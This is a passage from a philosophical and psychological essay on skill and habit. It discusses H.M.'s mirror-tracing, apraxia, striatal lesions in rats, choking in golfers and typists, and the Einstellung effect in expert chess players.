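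Asking people where they mean to aim might encourage strategies they would not otherwise use. Heirani Moghaddam, Cressman and Manson (2026), in *Implicit processes do not contribute to learning to reach*, did not ask, and they used a smaller mirror reversal that required people to reach only 20° away from the target. Only 11 of 20 people learned the task. Even these 11 showed no sign of unaware learning when the experimenters hid the cursor and told them not to use anything they had learned. By contrast, all 22 people who practised with a cursor that was simply rotated by 20° learned to correct for it, and their reaches stayed shifted when they tried to aim normally.

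These results make H.M.'s improvement more puzzling, as Wilterson and Taylor recognise. Tsay and colleagues suggest that he used deliberate strategies within each session. That could explain why he improved during a session, but he would have forgotten the strategy by the next day. Either he found it again more quickly each time, or he kept part of it in a form he could not recall. (Tracing a star is also a slower task than reaching for a target and allows people to correct their line as they go, so healthy people's reaches may not be a perfect guide to what he did.)

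If H.M. did keep part of a strategy, Stanley and Krakauer could give a better reply than the one they gave. They hold that people can know facts they cannot put into words, as in their example of the punch-drunk boxer. H.M. might have known which way to move the pencil at a corner without remembering that he had learned it. The second step of the usual argument would then be false, and the case would not threaten the view that skill depends on knowledge. But Stanley and Krakauer would have to give up their claim that he kept mainly acuity.

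### Reasoning, refinement and retrieval

Tsay and colleagues divide motor learning into three processes. Reasoning means working out how actions relate to their results. Refinement means adjusting a movement to make it more accurate or efficient. Retrieval means recognising a situation and recalling a suitable way of acting. A new cyclist has to work out what turning the handlebars does, learn how far to turn them, and eventually handle a bend without thinking about either.

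In one experiment on reasoning, researchers rotated a cursor by 60° and showed it to people only after a delay of 800 ms. The delay prevents automatic adjustment, so people had to work out what was wrong. On average they seemed to improve gradually, but few individuals did. Some suddenly found the answer, while others tried 60° in one direction and then 60° in the other. A group's smooth learning curve can therefore hide separate discoveries, which is another reason to be careful about inferring how people learn from the curve.

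An experiment that Huberdeau describes shows that refinement can work against what people intend, even when they know the right answer. The experimenters rotated the cursor and told people exactly how to aim to cancel the rotation. At first the cursor went to the target, but with more practice people's reaches drifted and their errors grew. This was probably because the cursor was not going where people had aimed their hand, and their movements adapted to reduce that mismatch even though the cursor was hitting the target.

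Huberdeau studied retrieval by limiting how much time people had to prepare a reach. People who have learned to correct for a rotation usually relearn the correction faster when they meet the rotation again. At first, they relearned it faster only if they had time to prepare, but after more practice they also did so when they had to hurry, so a correction that had once required deliberation had become automatic. The automatic adjustment that causes the drift did not change with practice, and Huberdeau concludes that this adjustment is unlikely to be how people learn skills.

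This is a plausible account of how knowledge could lead to a skill that outlasts the knowledge. A person works out what to do, practises it, and eventually retrieves it without having to work it out again. Tsay and colleagues say that once a strategy is fully stored, people may no longer be able to put it into words. H.M. may have gone through the same process, although nobody has shown that he did.

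Retrieval can produce new responses as well as repeat old ones. Huberdeau also had people play a video game in which they tilted a tablet to steer a car along a track. After practising on one track, they were better on other tracks that required different movements. They had apparently learned how to steer in general, not just a series of tilts. Tsay and colleagues call what people retrieve a "control policy", meaning a rule that links situations to actions. They argue that theories like Logan's can explain an expert's speed but not their flexibility. An expert has many control policies, each suited to a different context, and can switch between them when something goes wrong.

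However, most of the evidence for the three processes comes from tasks that people learn in minutes. The processes are also hard to separate. Tsay and colleagues describe experiments in which automatic adjustment seems to suppress deliberate strategies, so someone may stop looking for a better strategy because their movements have already partly adapted.

### Apraxia

Apraxia often follows a stroke in the left half of the brain. People with apraxia have trouble with movements they used to perform, although they are not paralysed and understand what they are asked to do. Ideomotor apraxia mainly affects gestures and miming the use of tools. John Hughlings Jackson, a nineteenth-century neurologist, noticed that patients sometimes make a movement automatically that they cannot make voluntarily. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* reports that later research has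 confirmed this in ideomotor apraxia. For example, a patient may wave goodbye when leaving but be unable to wave when an examiner asks.

Pavese gives two similar examples. One patient cannot make the sign of the cross when asked to, but makes it without difficulty on entering a church. Another cannot pick up a telephone on request, or even after deciding to, but picks it up when it rings. Pavese infers that such patients have lost a skill and kept a mere habit. Their surroundings can still trigger the action, but they no longer have agentive control over it, since they cannot start it at will. They also cannot improve it or find new ways of doing it.

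Someone could answer that the patients still have the skill but have lost one way of accessing it. Pavese's own account allows this. She says that an injured footballer keeps skills he cannot exercise, and that a drug could stop someone from speaking French without removing the ability. A stroke might similarly block a skill without destroying it. Pavese could reply that the drug wears off while the damage remains, but a footballer's injury may be permanent too.

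If the patient fails to pick up the phone even after deciding to, as in the second telephone example, the problem is not limited to following other people's requests. But it could still be a problem of access, because the patient's intentions may no longer be enough to start the movement unless the setting helps.

*Intermittent Alien Hand Syndrome and Callosal Apraxia in Multiple Sclerosis* describes a woman with the reverse pattern. She could perform actions correctly on request but acted oddly in everyday life, where her surroundings seemed to drive her hand more than her goals did. The difficulty may therefore lie in what triggers an action rather than in the action itself. This makes the access explanation more plausible, since brain damage can apparently impair either way of starting an action and spare the other.

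The two explanations make different predictions when the patient's goal changes but the setting stays the same. Suppose the first patient enters a church with a friend who has asked him not to make the sign of the cross. If he makes it anyway, Pavese's description fits. If he can hold back, or switch to his left hand because he is carrying something in his right, the action still follows his goals in that setting, and it is misleading to call it a mere habit. The church and telephone examples do not include such a change. People who answer a ringing phone usually want to speak to the caller, so picking it up may be automatic and still serve a current goal.

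Until someone runs such a test, apraxia shows less than Pavese claims: only that a person can lose the ability to start an action at will and still perform it well in its usual setting. If a skill must include that ability, the patient has lost the skill by definition, but what remains need not be a habit in the narrow sense.

Neither explanation covers every kind of apraxia. People with apraxia often struggle with everyday tasks such as shaving and cooking (*A preliminary study of white matter disconnections underlying deficits in praxis*), although a bathroom or kitchen provides all the usual prompts. *Reviewing the limb apraxia concept* describes a patient who misused real tools both in tests and in natural settings. The patient could recognise tools by name but could not pick one out from a description of its use, and did better when imitating. The clinicians who studied the case believed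 that the patient could no longer access knowledge of what tools are for. This was ideational, not ideomotor, apraxia. It fits the intellectualist view better than H.M.'s case does, because a failure of knowledge seems to have disrupted a practised skill.

### The striatum and the rats' five holes

Psychologists also connect skills with habits because both depend on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. As animals learn to work for a reward, the dorsomedial striatum, the part nearer the middle, supports goal-directed action. If conditions favour habit, control shifts to the dorsolateral striatum, which is further out. A similar shift occurs in skill learning, as slow and variable movements become fast and regular.

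Turner, Svegborn and colleagues (2022), in *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, asked whether these two parts of the striatum cooperate or compete. They trained rats to poke their noses into five holes from left to right to earn a sugar pellet. In the final version of the task, a rat that made a mistake had to wait five seconds and start again from the first hole. Healthy rats became faster and more regular with practice, and sped up as they went through the sequence.

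Before training, Turner and colleagues damaged the inner part of the striatum in some rats and the outer part in others. By the end of training, rats with inner damage averaged 117 correct sequences per session, compared with 67 for rats with outer damage. Rats with inner damage also started more sequences than healthy rats. The two parts therefore seem to compete, at least in this task, and the inner part seems to slow automatisation.

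Rats with damage to the outer part still learned the order of the holes and got faster with practice. They could poke the later holes as quickly as rats with inner damage, but they lingered at the first two, and their timing remained more variable. Turner and colleagues suggest that the outer part helps an animal retrieve and start a practised sequence.

Speed and regularity do not show that the sequence had become a habit in the narrow sense. To check for this, Turner and colleagues had given healthy rats an outcome devaluation test in an earlier experiment. Rats that could correct a mistake and carry on poked less when they were full of the pellets, even after twice as many training sessions. Rats that earned pellets only for perfect sequences did not reliably poke less. The rule for earning a reward made the difference, rather than the amount of practice.

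Even this result was not entirely clear, because the second group still responded to the change at two of the five holes. The rats also gave up quickly once pellets stopped arriving, which made the test unsuitable for comparing rats with different brain damage. Turner and colleagues therefore say the damage affected "automaticity", not habit.

Skills and habits both depend on the outer striatum, but this does not show that they are the same thing. Singing and swimming both depend on breath control, and an illness that affects breathing will harm both, yet singing is not a kind of swimming. If the outer striatum helps to start practised sequences, we would expect it to matter for a pianist's scales as well as for a nail-biter's habit, even if skills and habits are different.

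A shared brain region also does not show whether an action follows the animal's goals. Turner and colleagues needed the devaluation test to find out which healthy rats were poking for the sake of the food, because they could not have learned this from the fact that the outer striatum helps to start the five-hole sequence.

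## Do experts perform better when they stop attending?

Dreyfus held that experts who start to monitor their own performance stop performing as experts. Many athletes would agree. The American baseball player Yogi Berra asked how anyone could hit and think at the same time. Three findings from psychology seem to support this view. Skilled people often do worse when they monitor their movements, they may remember little of what they have just done, and their explanations of how they do it may be wrong.

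Bermúdez, in *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?*, describes how philosophers such as Michael Brownstein use these findings against intellectualism. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If experts controlled their movements by thinking about them, attending to the movements should help, or at least do no harm. But it does harm.
2. Such thinking would use working memory, which holds the information a person is using at the moment, so experts should be able to report it afterwards. But they often can't, or their reports are mistaken.
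3. Therefore experts do not control their movements by thinking about them.
4. Therefore skilled action runs without thought.

The last step goes beyond the evidence, because an action involves more than its movements. A golfer who pays no attention to her wrists may be thinking hard about the slope of the green. The earlier steps depend on what people attended to in the experiments and how the experimenters asked them about it.

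### Golfers and footballers

Beilock, Carr and colleagues, in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002), had 21 experienced golfers putt on an indoor carpet towards a square of red tape 1.2 to 1.5 metres away, where the ball was supposed to stop. After 20 practice putts, the golfers took 20 putts while distracted by a series of tones, saying "tone" whenever they heard a particular one. They took another 20 while attending to their swing, saying "stop" at the exact moment the club came to rest.

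The balls stopped 13.7 cm from the target on average when the golfers listened to tones, and 19.4 cm away when they monitored their swing. This difference is 1.26 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. The average had been 15.1 cm during practice, so the tones did not make the golfers' putting worse.

In a second experiment, ten novices and ten experienced footballers dribbled a ball around six cones, using only one foot at a time. In the distracting condition, they repeated the word "thorn" whenever they heard it in a list. In the monitoring condition, they heard a tone and had to say whether they had just touched the ball with the inside or the outside of the foot. All of them were right-footed. Their average times, in seconds, were:

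| | Practice | Monitoring the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, right foot | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced, left foot | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |
| Novice, right foot | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novice, left foot | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |

Experienced players were 1.8 seconds slower with the right foot when they monitored the foot than when they listened for a word, but 1.2 seconds faster with the left. Monitoring did not slow the novices either. This answers the objection that the golf result arose only because reporting on one's own movements is an awkward extra task, since that should also have slowed the novices and the experienced players' left feet.

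One popular explanation is that attention breaks a practised movement back into the steps a learner uses. The performer then has to start each step separately, which takes time and creates a chance of error between steps. This would explain why the right foot lost its advantage, but not why experienced players who monitored themselves were slower with their right foot than with their left. With ten players and two runs in each condition, that difference may be due to chance.

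In *From attentional control to attentional spillover*, Beilock and Gray (2012) also found that expert golfers putted least accurately when they had to judge whether a sound came closer to the start or the end of part of their swing. In *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, Flegal and Anderson taught 80 golfers (a figure from The University Record's *Overthinking and motor skills*) an unusual putt, then had them either describe it in detail or do an unrelated verbal task before trying it again. Describing the putt made it harder for the better golfers to repeat it, but not for the weaker ones. However, the "better" golfers were only of intermediate skill, and they had finished describing the putt before they took it again, so the result may reflect memory for movements more than attention during them.

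### Typists and their hands

Logan and Crump found a similar effect in typing, which they reported in *The Left Hand Doesn't Know What the Right Hand Is Doing* (2009). Before each word, a cue told skilled typists to type either all the letters or only those that belong to one hand. Typists who had to think about their hands became much slower and made more errors. But when colours picked out the same letters, the typists had no such trouble, so the difficulty did not come from having to leave letters out. The hand cues also caused disruption when there was no keystroke to hold back. (A typist told to use only the left hand can type the whole of "wasted", for example.)

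Logan and Crump explain this by dividing the control of typing into two loops. An outer loop chooses the words, and an inner loop turns them into keystrokes. Typists don't normally need to know which hand is doing what. To find out, they have to check the inner loop's output, and they slow the loop down to do so.

Skilled typists also know surprisingly little about the keyboard. Vanderbilt University (2013) describes a study by Kristy Snyder, Logan and others in which skilled typists could not say where many of the keys were. Novices did not seem to learn the positions as facts in the first place, so the skilled typists had probably not just forgotten them as their typing became automatic. This counts against the view that skills always begin as stated knowledge. An intellectualist could answer that typists know where the keys are in a practical way, which they show by hitting them, but then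 it is hard to say what this knowledge adds to the ability to type.

National Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing* describes another study, in which Logan and Crump changed what appeared on the screen so that it did not always match what people had typed. They asked 24 typists to say whether they had typed each of 600 words correctly. The typists tended to believe the screen, but their fingers slowed down after real mistakes, so their movements were sensitive to errors they did not know they had made. Ryle took readiness to notice mistakes as a mark of intelligence, but he was thinking of a person who notices them, and here the typists' judgments did not match their finger movements.

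Typists still have to decide what to write, because the inner loop cannot do that for them. A typist who attends to the sentence instead of the keys is still attending to the task, so none of this shows that people type without thinking.

### Two ways to fail under pressure

To choke is to perform worse than expected for one's skill when the stakes are high. On one theory, pressure makes people start monitoring movements they normally don't. On another, it distracts them, for example by making them worry about losing. The first theory suggests that performers should pay less attention to what they are doing, and the second suggests that they should pay more.

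Discover's *Why We Crack Under Pressure* describes an experiment in which Beilock and Carr tested the theories by teaching 54 people to putt. One group trained normally, another while listening for words, and a third in front of a video camera. Only the camera group performed as well under test conditions as they had before. Beilock concluded that they had got used to being self-conscious, which supports the monitoring theory. But the participants had only just learned to putt, so the experiment cannot show why champions choke.

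There is evidence for both theories. As Bermúdez reports, DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) compared two kinds of pressure, being watched and having a lot at stake. Being watched tended to impair tasks that depend little on working memory, while high stakes tended to impair tasks that depend on it heavily. The first result would be expected if being watched makes people monitor themselves, and the second if high stakes distract them.

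Bermúdez follows the philosopher David Papineau in distinguishing two failures. Performers get "the yips" when they think about automated parts of an action, and they "choke" when they lose their focus on the action as a whole. Steve Blass, a successful baseball pitcher who suddenly could not throw accurately, is a famous case of the yips. Bermúdez compares choking to the everyday slip of setting out for the sweet shop and driving home instead. The driver still controls their movements, but those movements no longer serve what the driver meant to do.

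According to Bermúdez, the yips affect players who start the play, such as pitchers, but not those who react to others or move continuously, as footballers mostly do. Yet footballers studied by Beilock and colleagues did get worse when they monitored their feet. Most likely, monitoring can disrupt continuous movements too, but footballers seldom have time for it during a match, while a pitcher standing still before a throw has plenty.

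### What experts remember and what they get wrong

The evidence that experts forget what they have done comes mainly from golf. In a 2001 study, Beilock and Carr asked golfers to write down the steps in a typical putt and then to describe the last putt they had taken. Experts wrote more than novices about putting in general but less about their own last putt. Bermúdez calls this "expertise-induced amnesia". In *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution* (2002), Beilock, Wierenga and Carr found that experienced golfers remembered their putts well when they used a "funny putter" with an odd shape and weight. Apparently they remembered more because they had to pay attention to their movements again.

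Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson, in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, object that Beilock and Carr asked golfers to explain a putt rather than report what they were thinking. The golfers had to imagine that a friend had walked in and describe the putt so that the friend could repeat it. One expert wrote that he looked at the target, looked at the ball, took the putter back and swung through the ball. An observer could have written most of this list, and it would have fitted nearly any putt.

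Even a perfect test of memory would be weak evidence about attention. Someone who adds up a long column of figures attends to every subtotal but may not remember any of them a minute later. Experts may likewise attend to something briefly, use it and forget it. The funny putter experiment shows that unusual movements are easier to remember, but this doesn't prove that golfers pay no attention to normal ones.

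The best evidence that experts misdescribe what they do comes from cricket. Land and McLeod recorded batsmen's eye movements and found that the batsmen followed the ball for about the first 0.2 seconds, then looked ahead to where it would bounce. They usually lost sight of it before they hit it, although coaches tell batsmen to keep their eyes on the ball and many batsmen believe that they do.

A later study by Mann and colleagues weakens this evidence. They compared good club players with some of the most successful batsmen in history. The elite batsmen kept their heads pointed at the ball all the way. They also looked ahead twice, first to where the ball would bounce and then to where it would meet the bat, so they were much more likely to see themselves hit it. As Bermúdez says, the coaches' advice describes these players fairly well. It is still not exactly right, since their eyes leave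 the ball twice. A batsman can know what he is trying to do and still be mistaken about how his eyes do it.

### Attending to the effect of a movement

A golfer can attend to the details of her movement, such as the angle of her wrists; to its effect, such as where the ball is going; to strategy, such as the best line across the green; or to something unrelated, such as an exam she has tomorrow. Beilock and colleagues compared attention to details with distraction. They did not test attention to the effect or to strategy. They also had no condition in which golfers stopped attending to the putt altogether, since a golfer who listens for a tone every two seconds can still look at the target.

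Many more experiments have compared attention to the details of a movement with attention to its effect. In 1998 Wulf and colleagues found that people learned to use a ski simulator better if they focused on its wheels instead of their feet. Wulf proposes that attention to the body interferes with fast, automatic corrections. *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* (2021), by Chua and colleagues, combined dozens of such studies and found that focusing on the effect had an advantage of 0.26 standard deviations for immediate performance and 0.58 for learning.

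This advantage may be mostly an illusion. In *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus*, McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same studies, allowing for the possibility that researchers and journals had published favourable results more often than unfavourable ones. They found strong signs of this bias in the studies of immediate performance. After they corrected for it, the advantage fell to 0.01, and the data fitted the hypothesis of no average effect more than five times better than the alternative. For learning, measured by later tests, the corrected estimate was 0.15, but so uncertain that a fairly large benefit remains possible.

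The focus of attention may still matter in some cases, even though its average effect is near zero. McKay and colleagues estimated that the true effect on performance varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.40. If the effects follow a bell curve around 0.01, focusing on the movement's effect is better by at least 0.2 in about three cases out of ten, and focusing on the movement itself is better by that much in about as many. Some of this variation may come from differences in method, and nobody knows which circumstances favour which focus. But the variation counts against a general rule that people should keep their attention off their bodies.

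McKay and colleagues did not examine Beilock's comparison between monitoring and distraction, so they have not shown that her results are wrong, but their analysis is a reason to be careful about the size of the effect. Beilock and colleagues' experiments were small, and if researchers are more likely to publish small experiments that find large effects, the published effects will tend to be too large. The harm from monitoring seems likely to be real, since several experiments found it and it reversed for the footballers' weaker feet, but it may well be smaller than 1.26 standard deviations.

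### Montero's objection

The philosopher Barbara Montero argues that the monitoring experts do in laboratory studies differs from the attention they normally use. Golfers do not usually announce the end of their swing, and attending to that moment cannot help them aim because they have already hit the ball. Telling experts to attend to something useless may harm their performance even if they benefit from attending to what they choose.

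In a 2011 study that Arsal and colleagues describe, Toner and Moran asked expert golfers to correct a flaw in their own technique by consciously making an adjustment of their choice. The golfers putted as well as before. This task is closer to how experts attend to their movements than saying "stop" at the end of a swing, but the result shows only that such attention is sometimes harmless. A defender of Dreyfus could add that the golfers were correcting a fault, and that even Dreyfus could accept attention for that purpose.

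Montero also doubts that the people in these experiments were experts. She reserves the word for those who have practised thoughtfully and critically almost every day for about ten years and still do. Beilock's golfers were good but far from professional. They were students who had either played for at least two years in school teams or had a handicap below 8, which means they would normally need fewer than eight strokes more than a very good player to complete a round.

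This definition is stricter than the ordinary one. If experts are by definition people who practise thoughtfully, it is no discovery that expertise involves thought. The definition also leaves open whether they think during a match, because someone could think critically in practice all week and then play on Saturday without thinking. The comparison between elite and club batsmen is a better reason to take Montero's doubt seriously, because the very best players did something that good players did not.

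### What golfers think about before a putt

Beilock and colleagues proposed that experts may benefit from attending to their plans and results, partly because this keeps them from attending to each step of a movement. They also said that attention to movements can help during practice, when people are trying to change them. According to Toner, Montero and Moran in *Perils of Automaticity*, even in classical theories of skill, automatic movements are useful because they free performers to concentrate on strategy.

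To find out what golfers think about, Arsal and colleagues asked 26 skilled golfers (average handicap about 4) and 26 less skilled golfers (about 23) to think aloud. The golfers first practised saying whatever came to mind without explaining it. They then took putts of one or two metres, two in a row from the same spot before moving to a new one.

The skilled golfers reported six relevant thoughts per putt on average, compared with four for the others, although they should have reported fewer if their putting were automatic. They had about twice as many thoughts about strategy, such as how long the putt was or how hard to hit it. Both groups thought about their movements less than once per putt on average, with no reliable difference between them. The skilled golfers also said more when the putt was longer and when they took it from a new spot. This fits the claim by Christensen and his co-authors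 that skilled people use more cognitive control when a task is difficult or conditions change.

It may also explain why earlier studies found so little thinking. Toner and Moran's 18 experts reported only 39 thoughts in total, but they had already taken 15 putts from the same place. Beilock's golfers took 20 practice putts on a flat carpet before the putts that counted. On a real course, players putt on sloping grass and get one attempt from each spot.

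Think-aloud studies have limits too. Thinking aloud did not make the golfers less accurate, but it did slow them down. The skilled golfers had 46% more thoughts than the less skilled ones, but they also took 22% longer over their putts (about 22 seconds compared with 18), so part of the difference may come from having more time to talk. The experimenters knew which golfers were skilled and might have unintentionally encouraged them. Most importantly, the study shows that skilled golfers think more before a putt, but not that the thinking improves it. It also doesn't show what happens during the stroke itself, which takes only a moment.

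Interviews and diaries cover real competitions, but they are less reliable. Bermúdez cites a study in which professional rugby players said the most effective ways to cope with pressure were concentrating harder on the task and making more effort. In another study, athletes mentioned thoughts such as "I focus on what I should do". Other athletes have said the opposite. The basketball star Larry Bird said he sometimes passed the ball and realised it only a moment later.

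These reports need not conflict, because Bird may have been concentrating on the game without attending to each pass. But people who say afterwards that they concentrated may be repeating what coaches have told them, or explaining a success by giving themselves credit. "Concentrating on the task" could also mean that they attended to their movements, to the ball or to their opponents. Anyone who distrusts batsmen's reports about their eyes should not put much trust in these reports either.

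### Bermúdez on attention and goals

Bermúdez argues that the findings about choking and the yips support a form of intellectualism. He reasons that if thinking about the parts of an action leads to the yips, and losing focus on the whole action leads to choking, then skilled people must attend to the action they intend, not its parts. He concludes that every skilled action needs top-down control of attention, meaning that the person directs their attention according to their current goal rather than letting it go to whatever catches their eye.

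Bermúdez's main example is a football match against his friend Lucho, who has just scored for the other side. Seeing Lucho makes him want to chat with him and also to punch him. His sore foot makes him want to take off his boot, and the warm grass makes him want to lie down. He has a practised response to each of these. Merleau-Ponty described how a football pitch draws a player towards openings between opponents, but he mentioned only attractions related to football. Bermúdez thinks the others stay in the background because the player has a goal in mind, which makes what is relevant stand out and suppresses the rest.

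This is a good objection to the idea that the situation alone draws the right response from an expert, since most situations prompt several. But it is less clear that the player needs to reflect to choose between them. Someone who has played hundreds of matches may have learned not to notice warm grass on a pitch, just as the habitual smoker does not light up at a funeral. Bermúdez would have to show that this kind of learning is not enough. He admits that the case is less clear for routine skills such as tying shoelaces, though he believes the same argument applies.

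Distraction experiments create a further problem for Bermúdez. Beilock and colleagues describe a 1972 study in which skilled pianists sight-read music while repeating words they heard. Repeating the words did not significantly impair their playing. If keeping a goal in focus uses limited mental resources, as Bermúdez thinks, one would expect such a demanding second task to interfere. He could reply that keeping the goal in focus takes few resources when nothing tempts the pianist to do something else. In that case, experts would need a lot of top-down control under pressure but very little at other times.

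Bermúdez's view is also weaker than other kinds of intellectualism. The goal that guides attention need not take the form of a proposition, and the player need not be able to say why he acts as he does. Ryle could agree that a tennis player in the middle of a rally has his mind on the game. Bermúdez adds an account of what having one's mind on the game does.

### The skier's posture and the skier's snow

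Dreyfus's reply about the downhill skiers covered their thoughts about posture, snow and tactics. The experiments give him some support on posture, because monitoring a practised movement can make it worse, but almost none on snow and tactics. Sutton and colleagues describe an expert skier who notices that the powder is freezing as the sun leaves the slope and changes how she turns. She is attending to the conditions, and no experiment on monitoring one's own swing or feet shows that this would slow her down.

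Dreyfus's critics have not proved their case either. They have shown that skilled people often think about strategy, but Cappuccio could say that this thinking rarely improves performance. The results from the golfers who listened for tones give him some support. These golfers putted as well as they had in practice, even though the tones continued throughout each putt, which took about ten seconds including the time spent lining it up. The critics can answer that the golfers had little left to plan after 20 practice putts on a flat carpet.

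A better test would use an unfamiliar, sloping green and a more demanding distraction. Some golfers would do the distracting task only while planning the putt, and others only while swinging. If Cappuccio is right that such thinking rarely helps, neither group should putt much worse than usual. If Christensen and his co-authors are right, the golfers distracted while planning should do worse, especially on the most difficult slopes.

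## Does long practice make experts rigid?

Experts often adapt to changes better than anyone else. A concert pianist can usually cope with an unfamiliar piano or a sticking key, while a beginner may have to stop. Yet if practice makes people faster but less flexible, as Du and colleagues propose, those who have practised longest should have the most trouble when something changes. The experiments in which people hurried and pressed a key they knew to be wrong cannot show whether long practice makes experts rigid, because those people had practised for a few weeks at most.

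Theories of skill support both answers. If practice makes a familiar situation trigger a familiar response, experts should find it hard to produce a different one. But many researchers who study chess think that experts also learn to tell situations apart more finely. A master sees that one of the pawns in front of a king has moved and that an attack is now possible, while a beginner sees only a king behind some pawns. On this view, practice gives the master more responses and a better basis for choosing between them.

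### Bridge with different rules

In the late 1980s, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Some changes affected only how the game looked, such as new names for the suits, while others affected its structure. In ordinary bridge, whoever wins a round of four cards leads the next round, but under one new rule, whoever had played the lowest card led. According to Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts*, the experts had more trouble with the structural changes than the novices did. The experts still played better than the novices under the new rules.

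These two results are compatible. If an expert's score falls from 90 to 70 and a novice's from 40 to 35, the expert has lost more but is still far ahead. Practice can therefore make someone more vulnerable to a change without making them worse than people who have practised less.

Bilalić and colleagues object that a game with new rules is a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. They make the same objection to a study in which waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water in a tilted glass, because serving drinks without spilling them is a different skill from judging that angle. The objection is fair if the question is whether experts are rigid within their own field. But people also want to know whether a skill will survive a change in its rules, as when a driver moves to a country where people drive on the other side of the road,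 and the bridge study is relevant to that question.

### An early habit of the fingers

Du and colleagues cite an experiment in which an early way of performing a movement persisted although a better one was available. Over three weeks, 32 people learned to press sequences of eleven keys as fast as they could. They first memorised groups of two or three presses, then joined the groups. People tend to pause between groups while they recall the next one. A good grouping puts these pauses where the fingers are slow anyway, such as between two presses with the same finger, while a bad one puts them in the middle of an easy run across neighbouring fingers. Everyone learned some sequences with a good grouping and others with a bad one, and the groupings were reversed for half of the people.

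Nobody mentioned the groups after the first few days, yet two weeks later the rhythm of the badly grouped sequences was still closer to the bad grouping than to the good one. People also tended to be slower on the sequences where their rhythm was furthest from the good grouping.

Du and colleagues see this as an example of a habit that can block progress. But people abandoned the bad groupings faster than the good ones, and in the last four days they were no longer reliably slower on the sequences they had learned badly. Ordinary practice had removed much of the harm, though a trace of the early pattern remained. Three weeks is also too short to make anyone an expert, so the experiment shows how rigidity can begin but not whether it lasts.

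### When a good move hides a better one

Bilalić and colleagues wanted to test experts within their own field. They used the *Einstellung* effect (German for "set", as in a set way of thinking), which the psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated in 1942 with water jugs. With jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, you can measure out 100 by filling the largest and pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After five problems that could be solved this way, people had to measure out 20 units with jugs of 23, 49 and 3. The old method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but filling the first jug and pouring off 3 is quicker. More than 80% of people used the long method. When a later problem had only a short solution, 64% failed to solve it, compared with 5% of people who had not done the first five problems.

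The chess version needed no warm-up problems, because the players had known the familiar solution for years. It was the smothered mate, in which a player sacrifices the queen so that an enemy piece blocks its own king's escape. In the test position, this gave checkmate in five moves, but a less familiar solution took only three. Bilalić and colleagues gave players unlimited time to find the shortest win and had them think aloud. Those who missed the three-move solution then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate. All of them now found the three-move solution, so they had been capable of finding it before.

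A second experiment used five problems closer to those in ordinary games and asked for the best move. Every expert found it in the easiest problem, so only the other four showed differences between them. To measure the effect, Bilalić and colleagues also gave weaker players the versions without the familiar solution. The table shows how many players at each level found the better solution. (For the four harder problems, the result for grandmasters and international masters is a combined figure.)

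| Players | Familiar solution available? | Three-move mate | Four harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | Yes | 100% | 92% |
| International masters | Yes | 50% | 92% |
| Masters | Yes | 18% | 69% |
| Candidate masters | Yes | 0% | 35% |
| Class A (strong club players) | No | 63% | 91% |
| Class B | No | 13% | 66% |
| Class C (average players) | No | 0% | 47% |

Seeing a good solution made candidate masters perform like average players, who are about three standard deviations weaker and would normally have no chance of beating them. The effect was about as large for the stronger groups. Other experts guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find the three-move mate, but none did.

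Everyone noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. The grandmasters found the three-move mate after a median of seven seconds. The players who missed it searched for eight or nine seconds before giving up, so they did not fail by stopping too soon. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* describes a further experiment that recorded players' eye movements. Players said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the one they had already found. A practised idea can therefore direct a person's attention even while they are trying to find a different one.

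### What the strongest players did

The grandmasters saw the familiar mate too, but it did not stop them from finding the better one. Their perfect score may exaggerate their flexibility. Bilalić and colleagues fitted a curve to all the players' results and estimated that an average grandmaster had only a 64% chance of success, so another group of grandmasters might have done worse.

In the second experiment, stronger players saw the best move at once more often, but they were also more likely to find it when it did not come to mind at once. In three of the four harder problems, the two strongest groups found it in 11 of 12 such cases, compared with 13 of 24 for masters and 11 of 32 for candidate masters. This suggests that stronger players did not score better only because they already knew the rarer solutions.

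The third experiment tested twelve specialists in one type of position on long-term plans. In the first position, a standard plan worked. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and the plan failed, which all twelve recognised. In the third, the bishop was on the same square as in the second, but other changes made the plan work again. Most players mentioned the plan and rejected it. Four of the five grandmasters saw that it worked, and nobody else did. These four had also doubted the plan at first, but they were dissatisfied with the alternatives and went back to examine it more closely.

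The two ways of finding the best move support different accounts of skill. When a grandmaster sees a rare move at once, she may be making a practised response to finer details, as defenders of intelligent habits would expect. Logan's theory has trouble explaining this case, because the familiar solution should have left more memories and so should usually be recalled first. When a grandmaster returns to a plan she has rejected, she seems to be thinking deliberately, using her knowledge to judge that the other plans are not good enough. So grandmasters appear to be flexible partly because of the responses that practice has made automatic and partly because they can question those responses.

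Bilalić and colleagues conclude that more expertise cures inflexibility. This goes a little beyond their evidence, because they compared different people instead of following the same people as they improved. Players who were rigid from the start may never have become grandmasters. The experiments do show that highly expert players can be flexible, and that moderately expert ones can still get stuck on a familiar idea.

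Chess may also be unusually good at keeping people flexible, since nearly every game leads to a position the players have not seen before. A pianist who plays the same piece every week has less need to adapt. Dane argues in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* that how rigid experts become depends on their surroundings and where they direct their attention, so rigidity is avoidable. Bohle Carbonell, Stalmeijer and colleagues (2014) distinguish routine expertise from adaptive expertise, which lets people perform well when their tasks and methods change. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't explain how experts become flexible or rigid.

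### Deliberate practice

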